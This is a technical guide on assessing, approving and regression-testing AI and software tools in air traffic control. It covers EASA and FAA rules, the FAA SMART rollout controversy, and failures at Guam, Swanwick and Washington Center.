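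Planting more errors per controller produces more data, but controllers who have seen one error will look for others, so the result for each controller's first error should be reported separately. Repeated results from the same person are also not independent. If ten controllers face 30 errors each and miss three in total, the overall miss rate is 1%. But if one controller missed all three, that person's rate is 10%, and some controllers outside the test may miss errors just as often.

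### Quiet periods and long-term habits

Even a long test presents errors more often than they are expected to occur in service. Suppose a sector has 12 aircraft at a time and the tool hides one conflict per 10,000 flight hours. A controller working that sector would then face a hidden conflict about once every 830 hours. A two-hour session with one hidden conflict has more than 400 times that rate, and controllers who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual. The measured miss rate is therefore likely to be lower than the rate in service.

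Quiet periods reduce this problem but do not remove it. At NASA, Mercer, Homola and colleagues varied the length of simulation runs, the traffic density and the controllers' tasks. A provider could do the same and check whether detection gets worse towards the end of a long, uneventful session. The eight-minute periods in Toulouse and the short MAHALO exercises, each built around a conflict, could not show such a decline.

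A single session cannot show how controllers will perform after the tool has worked almost faultlessly for six months, when they may check it less and be out of practice at finding conflicts without it. To detect such changes, the provider would have to retest the same controllers, with new errors they cannot anticipate, after they have used the tool in daily work.

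## Obtaining approval from the aviation authority

Before a tool enters service, someone other than its developers has to accept the evidence for it. In the European Union, EASA would oversee the equipment for the conflict-planning tool from the earlier examples and the company that designs it, while the provider's own authority would oversee the change to the service. In the United States, the FAA both runs air traffic control and approves changes to it. Neither the EU nor the United States has binding aviation rules specific to machine-learned software, so authorities judge it under the rules that apply to any change.

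### The provider's change in the EU

Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, a provider must notify its competent authority of a planned change to its functional system. For a national provider such as BULATSA, the competent authority is normally the national one. The authority then decides whether to review the change. It must consider how likely the safety argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider, and how severe the consequences of the change could be. If the combination of likelihood and severity is significant, it must review the change.

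A provider's first machine-learned component will almost certainly be unfamiliar. The planning tool could also hide a conflict, so its provider should expect a review. A tool that sorts old radar tracks for an archive is just as unfamiliar but can do little harm, so the authority might not review it.

In a review, the authority checks whether the safety argument is valid. It can approve the argument, with or without conditions, or reject it. A condition might limit the planning tool to one sector for its first three months. The provider may put into service only the parts of the change whose argument the authority has approved.

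If the authority decides not to review the change, the provider can go ahead once it has completed its own change procedures, which the authority must have approved in advance. A tool can therefore enter service legally even if no one outside the provider has read its safety case. When a supplier says that a European authority "raised no objection", a buyer should ask whether the authority reviewed the safety case or decided not to.

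The approval covers one change in one operation. A provider elsewhere can reuse much of the evidence, but it must notify its own authority and make its own argument.

### The equipment and the company that designs it

Two regulations from 2023 added separate checks on equipment. Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 determines which document the equipment needs, depending mainly on its use.

| Use of the equipment | Document | Who issues it |
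|---|---|---|
| Communication between controllers and pilots, or helping controllers separate aircraft and prevent collisions | Certificate | EASA |
| Sending or receiving signals for communication, navigation or surveillance, such as a radar | Declaration of design compliance | The approved organisation that designed it |
| Other functions, such as managing traffic flow | Statement of compliance | The provider, or an approved design organisation |

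Under Regulation (EU) 2023/1769, an organisation that designs equipment in the first two groups needs EASA's approval. To get it, the organisation must show that it has suitable staff, procedures and control over its suppliers. Transitional arrangements apply to older equipment, so a provider that adds a learned function to an existing system should check which rules cover it.

The planning tool would probably need a certificate, because controllers would use it to keep aircraft apart. A tool that shows spacing markers on final approach would probably need one too. Software that only recommends departure times would probably need a statement of compliance. This classification doesn't depend on the AI Level or on whether the software uses machine learning.

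The approval system was designed for finished products and fits learned components poorly. Since COAST's models differ from airport to airport, the authorities must decide whether an approval covers one trained model or the procedure for training it. Approving each model gives stronger evidence about the software controllers will use. Approving the procedure takes less work, but it is safe only if every new model must also pass fixed tests on local data.

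### Article 108 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 108 brings these requirements into aviation indirectly, by amending Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic EU law on aviation safety. When the European Commission adopts certain further rules under that law for AI systems that are safety components, it must take the Section 2 requirements into account. The article therefore affects providers and manufacturers only through the resulting rules.

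Under this arrangement, two sets of inspectors don't have to examine the same spacing tool under two laws. Rule-makers can also adapt general requirements to air traffic control, where "human oversight" may have to happen within 42 seconds. However, the arrangement causes delay, because a provider cannot show compliance with aviation rules that do not exist yet.

### EASA's proposed rules

EASA is preparing these rules under task RMT.0742, which the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide into four parts. EASA will first write a general framework, then general guidance on how to comply. It will then adapt the rules for the areas of aviation named in Article 108, and finally for other areas, such as aerodromes. The regulations it intends to amend include 2017/373, both equipment regulations and the regulation on controllers' licences. Changes to the licensing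 regulation could affect what controllers must learn before they use an AI tool.

The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness that should maintain the current level of safety. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (AI Level 1) or cooperate with them (AI Level 2). Ethics is relevant to air traffic control because, in the 2024 concept paper on which EASA is building, it includes the risk that users lose their skills.

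Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not answered them when AVweb reported on the agency's AI conference in Cologne later that year. Until EASA's answers show which objections it accepts, an applicant cannot know which parts of the text will remain. Two disagreements described earlier bear directly on the text. IFATCA wants controllers' liability settled, and the FAA wants more measurements of the finished model than the draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, provides.

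EASA's second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026 but had not yet released it when AVweb reported on it. The first consultation was difficult for providers because they had to comment on general specifications before they could see which ones would apply to their equipment and how an authority would check compliance.

| Text | Status | Effect on a provider today |
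|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 | Binding | Must notify changes and support them with a valid argument |
| Regulations 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 | Binding | Equipment needs the right document, and some designers need approval |
| AI Act, Article 108 | Binding | None directly; it governs how the Commission writes aviation rules |
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Guidance | Useful as a basis for agreement with the authority |
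| NPA 2025-07 | Draft | None, though it shows what EASA is likely to ask for |
| Second proposal | Planned | None |
| June 2026 concept paper, including Level 3 | Proposed revision of guidance | None |

A provider that applies now should agree in writing with its authority on which edition of the guidance it will follow. Otherwise, an assessor may judge evidence collected under the 2024 paper against objectives that EASA wrote later.

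### The HUCAN proposal

The SESAR research project HUCAN (Holistic Unified Certification Approach for Novel systems based on advanced automation) has worked on a more unified way to certify highly automated systems in air traffic management. In its holistic approach, assessors consider the technology together with the people, procedures and legal responsibilities around it. The project also promotes designing systems with certification in mind from the start.

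The developer of the climb predictor would discuss the operational design domain and the controller's role with the authority before training the model. If the authority then says that it will not give any safety credit for the controller's oversight, the developer can still add an independent check. The same objection after training and simulation might add a year of work.

An authority that helps shape a design during early discussions may find it harder to reject later. A different team could make the final assessment to reduce this risk. HUCAN's method is a research result with no legal force, so a provider that uses it must still satisfy the regulations in the table.

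### The UK's approach

The United Kingdom kept Regulation 2017/373 in its own law after leaving the EU, so providers such as NATS still notify the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) of changes, and the CAA decides whether to review them. The EU's 2023 equipment regulations came later and do not apply in the UK.

The CAA has built its AI strategy on five principles that the UK government proposed for all regulators: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Principles can cover a new kind of system without new legislation, but they give an applicant little idea of how much evidence is enough. A British provider therefore depends more on early agreement with the CAA about test sizes and pass marks. A company that sells the same tool in both markets may save work by preparing its evidence against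 EASA's more detailed objectives.

### The FAA's roadmap and internal approvals

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during use. It calls for an incremental approach that starts with less critical uses and applies the experience gained there to more critical ones. It warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with people and organisations. The roadmap sets a direction for future policy but does not give air traffic software a separate approval route.

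Changes to US air traffic control instead go through the Air Traffic Organization's safety process, described earlier. Under FAA's safety manual, the process starts with a preliminary assessment, which determines how rigorous the safety work must be. Approving the safety requirements, accepting the risk and approving the safety document are separate decisions that come later. An official who "signed off" a tool may therefore have made only one of them. For example, an engineer may have agreed that a backup display is feasible without accepting the risk of running the tool when the display fails.

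New systems also pass through the FAA's acquisition process, in which an in-service decision authorises operational use.

The Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service (AOV) oversees the Air Traffic Organization independently under FAA Order 1100.161. Earlier editions of the safety manual required AOV's approval for changes to separation minima and for the measures used to control high-risk hazards. A planning tool that changes no separation minima and has no high-risk hazards might therefore enter service without specific approval from AOV. Because AOV and the Air Traffic Organization are both part of the FAA, the public depends on the agency to publish enough for outsiders to check its decisions.

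### SMART, from contract to nationwide use

The FAA's SMART tool is a public test case for this process. On 16 June 2026, FAA adviser Steve Fulton described its planned start as a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). The FAA had not then announced a supplier, and key details of what the tool would do were still undefined.

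Six days later, the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced a contract with the company Air Space Intelligence. The contract covers FMDS, the new software for the FAA's Command Center, and SMART, an enhancement of FMDS. The FAA began to use SMART around Washington on 21 September, 13 weeks after the announcement.

Thirteen weeks would be a very short time to develop and verify such a tool from scratch, but the company's chief executive described its technology as commercially proven and already in use at major airlines. That experience is relevant, but an airline plans only its own flights, while the FAA balances all operators' flights against airport and sector capacity. A prediction error that makes one airline waste some fuel could lead the FAA to send too many aircraft to the same sector.

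The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the results and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes the recommendations to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to use them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

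SMART would probably be Level 1B on EASA's scale. The main hazard is excessive controller workload. Suppose a storm closes a route, and SMART recommends moving eight flights into a neighbouring sector whose controller can handle 12 aircraft at a time. If the forecast is wrong by 15 minutes, the eight may arrive while ten others are still there. The controller would then have 18 aircraft and have to find the conflicts among them without help from SMART.

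The reviewers should catch many bad recommendations if they use different information from one another. If the Command Center and the local manager simply trust the specialists, their reviews add no protection.

### The published evidence

By 10 November, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, according to FAA figures that Ryan reports. Each flight saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Over 50 days, at fewer than four flights a day, the savings came to 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons.

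These figures describe the tool's benefits, but even for that purpose they need context. The savings could be relative to the airline's original plan or to the route a flow manager would have chosen without SMART, and only the second comparison would show what the tool adds. Some flights may also have lost time even though the average flight saved it. It would help to know how many recommendations staff rejected, because 180 reroutes from 200 recommendations would suggest a very different tool from 180 out of 2,000.

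A more useful safety measure would be how often a reroute pushed a sector above its capacity. Even if that had happened in none of the 180 cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 1.7%, or 1 reroute in 60.

On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centres. Lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any nationwide deployment, but the announcement came 50 days after the launch, and the 90 days would have ended on 20 December. The evaluation could continue during the expansion, and 22 centres will produce data faster than one region. But the FAA gave up some of the time it had to find problems in one region before they could affect the others.

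Neither period would have included summer, when thunderstorms cause some of the hardest days for flow managers in the eastern United States. Results from a mild autumn are weak evidence of how SMART will perform in July. The FAA could address this by replaying recorded summer traffic and scheduling a separate evaluation for the first storm season.

### The critics and the FAA's replies

On the day of the launch, Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called on the FAA to suspend SMART at least until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests showed that it was safe. *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* (Belmore, 2026) reports his statement that controllers had not been consulted on the design or trained to use the tool. The FAA's position was that its staff review every recommendation, that local leaders can decline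 them, and that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. The heads of four large airlines praised the tool in the FAA's announcement.

The controllers' union, NATCA, said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART (Daleo, 2026, *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). This is hard to reconcile with the FAA's safety manual, which describes a joint programme with NATCA for finding local hazards before they cause incidents. Controllers do not operate SMART, but they handle the traffic it rearranges and would be the first to notice if its recommendations made a sector harder to work.

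*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a talk with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, however, he and 24 other lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool. In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They asked whether the FAA had made a formal in-service decision, whether it had completed and signed a safety document, and whether it had waived or shortened any normal steps to meet the launch date.

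They also asked about M-25-21, a White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. The lawmakers say it classifies AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Such systems need testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough training for their operators. An agency that decides its system is not high-impact must record the decision in writing.

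The lawmakers have the stronger case for caution, since a recommendation that managers usually accept has nearly the same effect as an instruction. The FAA could argue that SMART controls nothing, because people decide whether to act on its recommendations. Either way, a written determination should exist, and publishing it would answer this question with little effort.

The FAA replied by email that it was continuing to test SMART, train employees and assess the programme, according to Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*. The magazine found nothing in the material it reviewed about what training local decision-makers had completed or what criteria they used to accept a recommendation. A local manager can decline a recommendation, but the letter also raises the question of whether a controller can reverse one that the manager has already accepted.

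On 13 November, three days after the nationwide expansion, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop, which kept flights from taking off. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This is a good reason to rule it out, and the timing is weak evidence to the contrary. But SMART could also do harm without a data connection, because a bad forecast can reach controllers through the managers who act on it.

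On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive proof of validation before the expansion. They asked for the data used to validate the tool and for details of its safeguards against outages, and requested a reply by 30 November. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment. In October, Democrats on the House transportation committee had asked for an audit.

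The critics have not shown that SMART is unsafe, and some of their wording implies that it directs aircraft, which it does not. The FAA may well have a complete and signed safety assessment. In its public replies, however, the FAA has mostly explained who makes the final decision. It has not said how accurate the forecasts are or how often the people involved in the decision catch a bad one.

### Questions for an assessor

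The lawmakers' questions are a good starting point for judging an AI tool in air traffic control. The table adapts some of them to apply to any provider and adds others based on the approval rules and test methods described above.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Who decided that the tool could enter service, and when? | A signed and dated decision that names the rule it was made under |
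| Did anyone outside the provider examine the safety argument? | The authority's approval and conditions, or its decision not to review |
| What exactly does the approval cover? | Software and model versions, sectors, altitudes, traffic and operating modes |
| Did anyone skip or shorten a normal step? | A list of those steps, with reasons and the name of the person who agreed |
| How does the tool perform in severe weather, with poor data and during outages? | Results for each condition, with the number of cases tested |
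| Which results come only from the supplier? | The provider's own results on data the supplier has not seen |
| Can users catch the tool's errors? | Training records and results from tests with planted errors |
| Who can override a recommendation, and until when? | A written procedure that covers recommendations a manager has already accepted |
| How often do users reject the tool's advice? | Counts of accepted and rejected recommendations, with reasons |
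| What result would stop the trial or allow it to expand? | Limits that the provider wrote down before the trial began |
| Who objected, and what happened next? | Comments from controllers, engineers and airlines, with the provider's replies |
| Does any of the evidence rely on a draft rule or standard? | The edition used, and the authority's written agreement to it |

An authority could approve a tool with an incomplete rejection log on condition that the provider starts a proper one on the first day. It should not give conditional approval when results for poor data or outages are missing, because the first evidence of how the tool handles them would then come from live traffic.

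## Regression testing after a software change

Approval covers a particular version of a tool, but providers keep changing their software to fix faults, add functions or suit local traffic. Professional programmers typically introduce one fault for every 30 to 100 lines of code, according to the independent enquiry report *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). At that rate, a 300-line change starts with three to ten faults. Some will be in the new function, and others will break functions that worked before. The procedure below is for rule-based software, in which engineers can trace a change from one part of the program to the next. Retraining a model can alter its output for any input, so a retrained model needs different tests.

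### From the change request to installation

Suppose a spacing tool uses a table with six aircraft categories to look up the minimum wake separation for each pair of aircraft. The provider then moves some aircraft types into a new seventh category, so the table grows from 36 entries to 49.

| Step | What the provider does in this example |
|---|---|
| Describe the change | Lists the new entries, the aircraft types that move and the software version |
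| Trace what it touches | Finds every display, data feed and other tool that uses the categories |
| Reassess the hazards | Considers what happens if an aircraft gets the wrong category |
| Choose tests to repeat | Repeats the tests of the 36 old entries and of everything the trace found |
| Add tests for the new behaviour | Tests the 13 new entries, and an aircraft with no category |
| Compare with a baseline | Replays a recorded week of landings through both versions |
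| Rehearse installation and reversal | Installs the new version on a spare system, goes back to the old one and times both |
| Notify the authority | Sends the description and waits for approval if the authority reviews the change |
| Install in steps | Starts with one runway at quiet hours |

EASA's notification form asks about people and procedures too, so the description should mention that controllers must learn which aircraft have moved.

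A change impact analysis traces what a software modification could affect and reassesses the hazards. Under ED-109A/DO-278A, developers who modify existing software review the safety assessment, analyse the effects on requirements and architecture, identify the affected area and reverify it. If the new hazards call for a higher assurance level, the existing evidence may no longer be sufficient. The affected area is often larger than the modified code. For example, if a wake table changes, an arrival manager that reads it could propose a different landing order even though its own code is unchanged. Two functions that exchange no data can also affect each other if they share memory or processor time.

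### Repeating every test or selecting some

A suite of 6,000 ten-minute tests takes 1,000 hours, or about four days on ten test systems running day and night. If the impact analysis reduces the list to 600 tests, the same systems finish in ten hours. Speed matters when the change corrects a dangerous fault, because controllers must keep using the faulty version until the new one is ready.

Rerunning every test guards against errors in the impact analysis. A smaller selection is safe only if it includes every test whose result the change could alter. Engineers can record which lines of code each test runs and select the tests that run a modified line. This works well for changes to code, but it can miss tests affected by a changed setting, a new radar or an increase in traffic, because these don't modify any lines.

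Let *C* be the extra cost of the full suite, *L* the loss if a fault gets into service, and *p* the probability that only the omitted tests would have found such a fault. Repeating everything is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If the extra tests cost €50,000 and a failure in service would cost €10 million, the tests are worth running when *p*, the probability that they prevent such a failure, exceeds 0.5%. Few impact analyses can show that *p* is lower than that, so it usually makes sense to run selected tests during development and the full suite on the final version.

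When there is no time for the full suite, the provider can run a random sample of the omitted tests to check the impact analysis. If it runs 299 of the 5,400 and all pass, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the omitted tests would fail. That could still be 50 failures, so the sample is not enough to approve the change. But one failure caused by the change would show that the impact analysis had missed a connection.

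The software standard at NATS falls between these approaches. Walmsley and colleagues report that it requires engineers to reinspect changed code and to test both the modified and unmodified parts of every changed module. These checks protect against side effects within a module, but the standard does not require engineers to retest an unedited module, even if that module will now receive more data than ever before.

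### Comparing with a recorded baseline

A baseline is the recorded output of the approved version, together with the exact software, settings and input data that produced it. At an airport with 600 landings a day, a recorded week gives about 4,200 pairs of aircraft. If 3% of aircraft move to the new wake category and the landing order is random, about 6% of pairs include at least one of them, so the two versions should give different distances for at most about 250 pairs. A difference in any other pair means the change had an unintended effect.

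Engineers should decide which differences to expect before they see the results, just as they should set a pass mark in advance. They also need to be able to find the records later. Walmsley and colleagues found that the original review and test records for one module were in the United States, and retrieving them took several weeks.

A baseline shows what the old version did, which may not be what it should have done. If both versions give the same wrong distance, comparing them will show no difference. Some tests therefore have to compare the output with the written requirement instead.

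### Installing the new version and going back

A provider needs to be able to return to the old version under pressure, and should rehearse doing so. The rehearsal should use flight data that the new version has created or modified, because the old version may not be able to read it. It should also cover the order of recovery. When engineers restored a failed server at NATS in 2014, they had to choose which of two systems would supply the flight data. Copying the data in the wrong direction would have seriously degraded the service, according to Walmsley and colleagues.

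The FAA learned the value of gradual installation with ERAM, the system that processes flight and radar data at US en route centres. *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes how centres first ran ERAM for four to eight hours on weekday mid-shifts, then for 48 hours at weekends, and then for longer periods until it ran continuously. In November 2011, a critical software failure at Salt Lake City forced the centre to go back to the old system for several hours. The FAA then returned its two main test sites to an earlier version of ERAM.

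The FAA declared a version of ERAM ready for initial use at its Houston centre in April 2012, but software problems kept the centre from using it in the daytime and at peak periods. A provider should therefore set conditions for each step of a rollout, including a minimum amount of busy traffic, not just a number of days.

### Notifying the authority of a later change

Point ATM/ANS.OR.A.045 of Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires a provider to notify the authority of later changes as well as the first installation. EUROCONTROL's *Notification* (2019), a set of workshop slides, quotes two further duties. The provider must give the authority any extra information it requests for its decision on a review, and must inform other affected service providers and, where feasible, affected aviation businesses such as airlines. If the planned change alters materially after that, the provider must update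 the authority.

This duty still applies when the manufacturer makes only a small update. EASA explained in 2024 that an approved manufacturer may design and implement minor changes to certified or declared equipment if it notifies EASA. The air navigation service provider must still notify its own authority, so it should ask for the manufacturer's list of changes even when the certificate stays the same. EASA is still developing its guidance on equipment, and its *NPA 2025-06* (2025) proposes amendments based on experience with the first approvals.

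### Local settings and the Guam accident

A central laboratory can test a new version thoroughly and still miss a failure at a particular site, because each site has its own radars, sector boundaries, neighbouring centres and alert settings. The Inspector General's 2012 audit found that the FAA's laboratory had tested ERAM's basic software but had not fully tested its connections to radars, other automation systems and multiple sectors. *FAA Has Made Progress Fielding ERAM* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) reports that, because of cost, the FAA was deferring some site-specific changes that controllers considered necessary.

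Running the whole suite with every site's settings would take a lot of resources, but a short test of the essential functions would not. Thirty tests at each of 20 centres would total 600. The tests have to use the settings file that each site will load, because an idealised copy may lack the local change that causes a failure.

The accident in Guam shows what such a test could find. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill on its approach to the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The FAA's radar system there had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low, but it gave no alert.

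According to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), from the US accident investigators' files, Guam's minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) had produced many nuisance alerts, so FAA staff limited it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. If the warning would otherwise have covered the full circle, this change removed 96% of the protected area, including the approach to the airport. Staff reportedly agreed to this as a temporary measure, but no document recorded the agreement. The setting took effect in February 1995, and engineers carried it over into a new software version that entered service in April 1996.

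The NTSB found failings by the crew and listed the FAA's intentional inhibition of the warning as a contributing factor. According to Flight International, investigators said a working warning could have helped prevent the crash.

Simulating an aircraft flying too low near the airport, with Guam's own settings, would have exposed the problem at once. Comparing the 1996 version with the previous one would have missed it, because neither would have given an alert. Temporary settings also need an owner and an expiry date as well as testing, because the warning stayed inhibited even after an FAA evaluation noted the problem in July 1995.

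After the accident, the FAA recertified the warning at all 193 sites that had it. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, the settings did not match a new radar. Test flights at 23 sites revealed a gap in coverage at Florence, South Carolina. The FAA restored the warning at Guam within three weeks, with adjusted settings, but it still produced an average of 18 nuisance alerts a day. The original complaint was valid, and turning off nearly the whole function had hidden the problem without fixing it.

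### Swanwick, December 2014

At 14:44 on 12 December 2014, NATS's centre at Swanwick in southern England lost the server that supplied flight information to controllers of high-level traffic. Controllers kept aircraft safely apart with manual methods, but 353 flights had delays totalling 14,863 minutes, an average of 42 minutes each. Airlines cancelled about 150 more.

Walmsley and colleagues traced the failure to a fault from the 1990s. The software kept lists of the controller and supervisor roles in use. It should have allowed 193 roles, but one check used the 151-role limit for civil roles. On 11 December, NATS added military roles, and the next day the total reached 153 for the first time.

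Even then, the system kept working until a controller pressed the wrong button and requested Watching Mode, a function left over from early training. The request made the server build a list of all 153 roles, which failed the check. The server shut down, as its designers had intended it to do after an unexplained error. The backup server then received the same command and shut down for the same reason.

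Controllers had been making this mistake several times a week without any effect. Tests had not found the fault either, because they all used too few roles:

| Test | Number of roles |
|---|---|
| Test of the module with the fault | Unknown, but seven would have been enough to pass |
| Acceptance test of the complete system | More than 130, but fewer than 151 |
| Usual laboratory set-up before the failure | 146 |
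| In service on 12 December | 153 |

The module test achieved 100% decision coverage, meaning that every condition in the code had come out both true and false. Decision coverage does not require the list to be any particular length.

This failure needed only two conditions, Watching Mode and more than 151 roles. Engineers could have tested each of the five modes with the usual number of roles, the new number and the permitted maximum. Of these 15 tests, those at the maximum would have exposed the fault even if nobody had suspected that the wrong limit existed. Testing every combination of workstation modes would be impossible, because just 14 workstations with five modes each have about six billion combinations, which would take 190 years to test at one per second.

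Walmsley and colleagues are more doubtful about testing. They accept that the laboratory could reach 193 roles, but point out that the traffic would not be realistic, and they think code inspection offered a better chance of finding the fault. The objection about traffic is weak for this test, because realistic traffic matters much less for checking whether a server survives a command than for studying controllers. But their warning about hindsight is fair, because engineers in 2014 had no reason to single out Watching Mode from hundreds of other functions.

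The recovery also shows why engineers should ask early what has recently changed. NATS engineers restored the service after about an hour, before they knew the cause, and left the new roles in place. At 20:45 they realised that 153 roles were still active and that another wrong button press could stop the server again. The manager in charge ordered them to remove seven immediately. NATS corrected the limit on 18 December and installed the correction overnight on 7–8 January. Removing Watching Mode would have taken several person-years, mostly because of the retesting.

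### Washington Center, August 2015

On 15 August 2015, ERAM failed at the en route centre that handles high-level traffic around Washington, DC. A recent upgrade had added a window where controllers could keep data they often used. According to the FAA's statement in Avionics Today's *ERAM Not the Cause of Major Flight Delays, FAA Says* (2015; an update to the article contradicts its headline), the system should have erased settings that controllers deleted, but they stayed in memory until they filled the available space, which used up processing power that the rest of the system needed.

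The FAA first counted 492 delays and 476 cancellations. Controllers used backup systems and procedures for several hours, and the three main Washington-area airports handled between 70% and 88% of their normal Saturday traffic, according to AINonline's *Eram Software Function Caused Automation Lapse, FAA Says* (2015). A later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2018) reported effects on thousands of flights over several days.

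An ordinary test of the new window, in which an engineer creates a window, deletes it and sees it disappear, would have passed. To find the fault, engineers had to repeat these steps thousands of times and check that memory use returned to its starting level. Suppose there is room for 100,000 leftover settings and controllers make 5,000 changes a day. The system would fail after 20 days, but an eight-hour test at the same rate would fill less than 2% of the space. That test could still reveal the problem if engineers measured memory, because the steady growth is visible long before the system fails. EASA's guidance on software assurance includes resource usage and overload tolerance for this kind of reason.

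The impact analysis also needed to cover memory and processor time. A convenience window does not calculate separation or alter a flight plan, so tracing only the flow of flight data would have made it look harmless. One advantage was that the FAA could suspend the window without removing the rest of the upgrade.

### Faults that repeated tests do not reach

Rerunning existing tests would probably not have prevented any of these failures. Rerunning works best when new code breaks an old function that already has a good test. It also works when a fault returns after engineers have fixed it, provided they kept the test that exposed it. Old problems did come back in ERAM, and the Inspector General's 2012 audit warned that developing new functions while still correcting old ones made this more likely.

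| Fault | Will repeating the old tests find it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| New code breaks an old function | Yes, if a test covers that function | A trace that leads to the right test |
| A corrected fault returns | Yes, if engineers kept a test for it | A permanent test for every correction |
| A new function slowly uses up memory | Only if the tests run long enough or measure memory | Long runs with many users |
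| A local setting disables a function | Only with that site's settings | A test against the requirement at each site |
| A new configuration exposes an old fault | Not if the tests stay within the old range | Tests at the permitted maximum, and inspection |
| A rare input exposes an old fault | Only if a test happens to use that input | Tests with unusual inputs, and a fallback |

The last kind of fault can cause a failure even without a recent change. This happened in August 2023, when an unusual flight plan stopped the UK's flight-planning system. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) examines the incident.

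Failures that reach an official report are the ones testing missed, so these cases cannot show how many faults regression testing stops. Testing sometimes also finds faults that engineers were not looking for. When the FAA tested an emergency correction to ERAM in 2011, it discovered a separate critical fault that had been in the software for at least a year.

Many old faults will remain after regression testing. Walmsley and colleagues report about 2 known faults per 10,000 lines in recently changed code for the Swanwick server, a rate they consider comparable with that of good safety-critical software. At that rate, the complete system of more than 2 million lines would contain at least 400 faults. Walmsley and colleagues therefore advise providers to assume that unknown faults remain when designing procedures and training.

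## Regression testing after a model is retrained

When engineers add a wake category to a table, they can list in advance which pairs of aircraft should get a different distance. They cannot do this for a retrained model, because training adjusts all of the model's weights together, so new data about one aircraft type can change the predictions for every other type. Engineers can still trace which displays and tools use the model's output, but they cannot assume that any part of the model has stayed the same.

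Models can differ even if the data and design have not changed. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image-recognition networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would cause new mistakes on 5.2% of images without changing the accuracy. Starting the new training run from the old model's weights did not prevent such mistakes.

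Developers can limit the problem by training separate models, for example one for jets and one for turboprops. Retraining the turboprop model then cannot affect how the system handles jets, but each model has less data to learn from.

### New errors behind a better average

A new error is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Machine-learning researchers call it a negative flip. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sorts test cases into four groups by whether each version was right, and calculates the rate of new errors by dividing their number by the number of cases.

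Suppose developers retrain the climb predictor in the planning tool, then run the tool with the old and new predictors on 100,000 recorded pairs of aircraft. For each pair, the tool either lists a conflict or does not. The numbers are invented.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 99,850 | 50 |
| **Old version wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The old version makes 100 errors and the new one makes 80. To find out whether this could be chance, the provider can use McNemar's test, a paired comparison that looks only at cases where exactly one version is wrong. There are 120 of these. If the versions were equally good, each case would be as likely to be a new error as a corrected one. The test statistic is

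(70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 3.33,

which gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. Equally good versions would therefore differ by this much or more about 7% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% threshold. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give a *p*-value of about 0.14, because that calculation ignores the fact that both versions faced the same cases.

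The totals also say nothing about where the new errors fall. Suppose 2,000 of the pairs include a turboprop:

| Group | Cases | Old errors | Corrected | New errors | Errors after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a turboprop | 2,000 | 5 | 1 | 35 | 39 |
| All other pairs | 98,000 | 95 | 69 | 15 | 41 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 80 |

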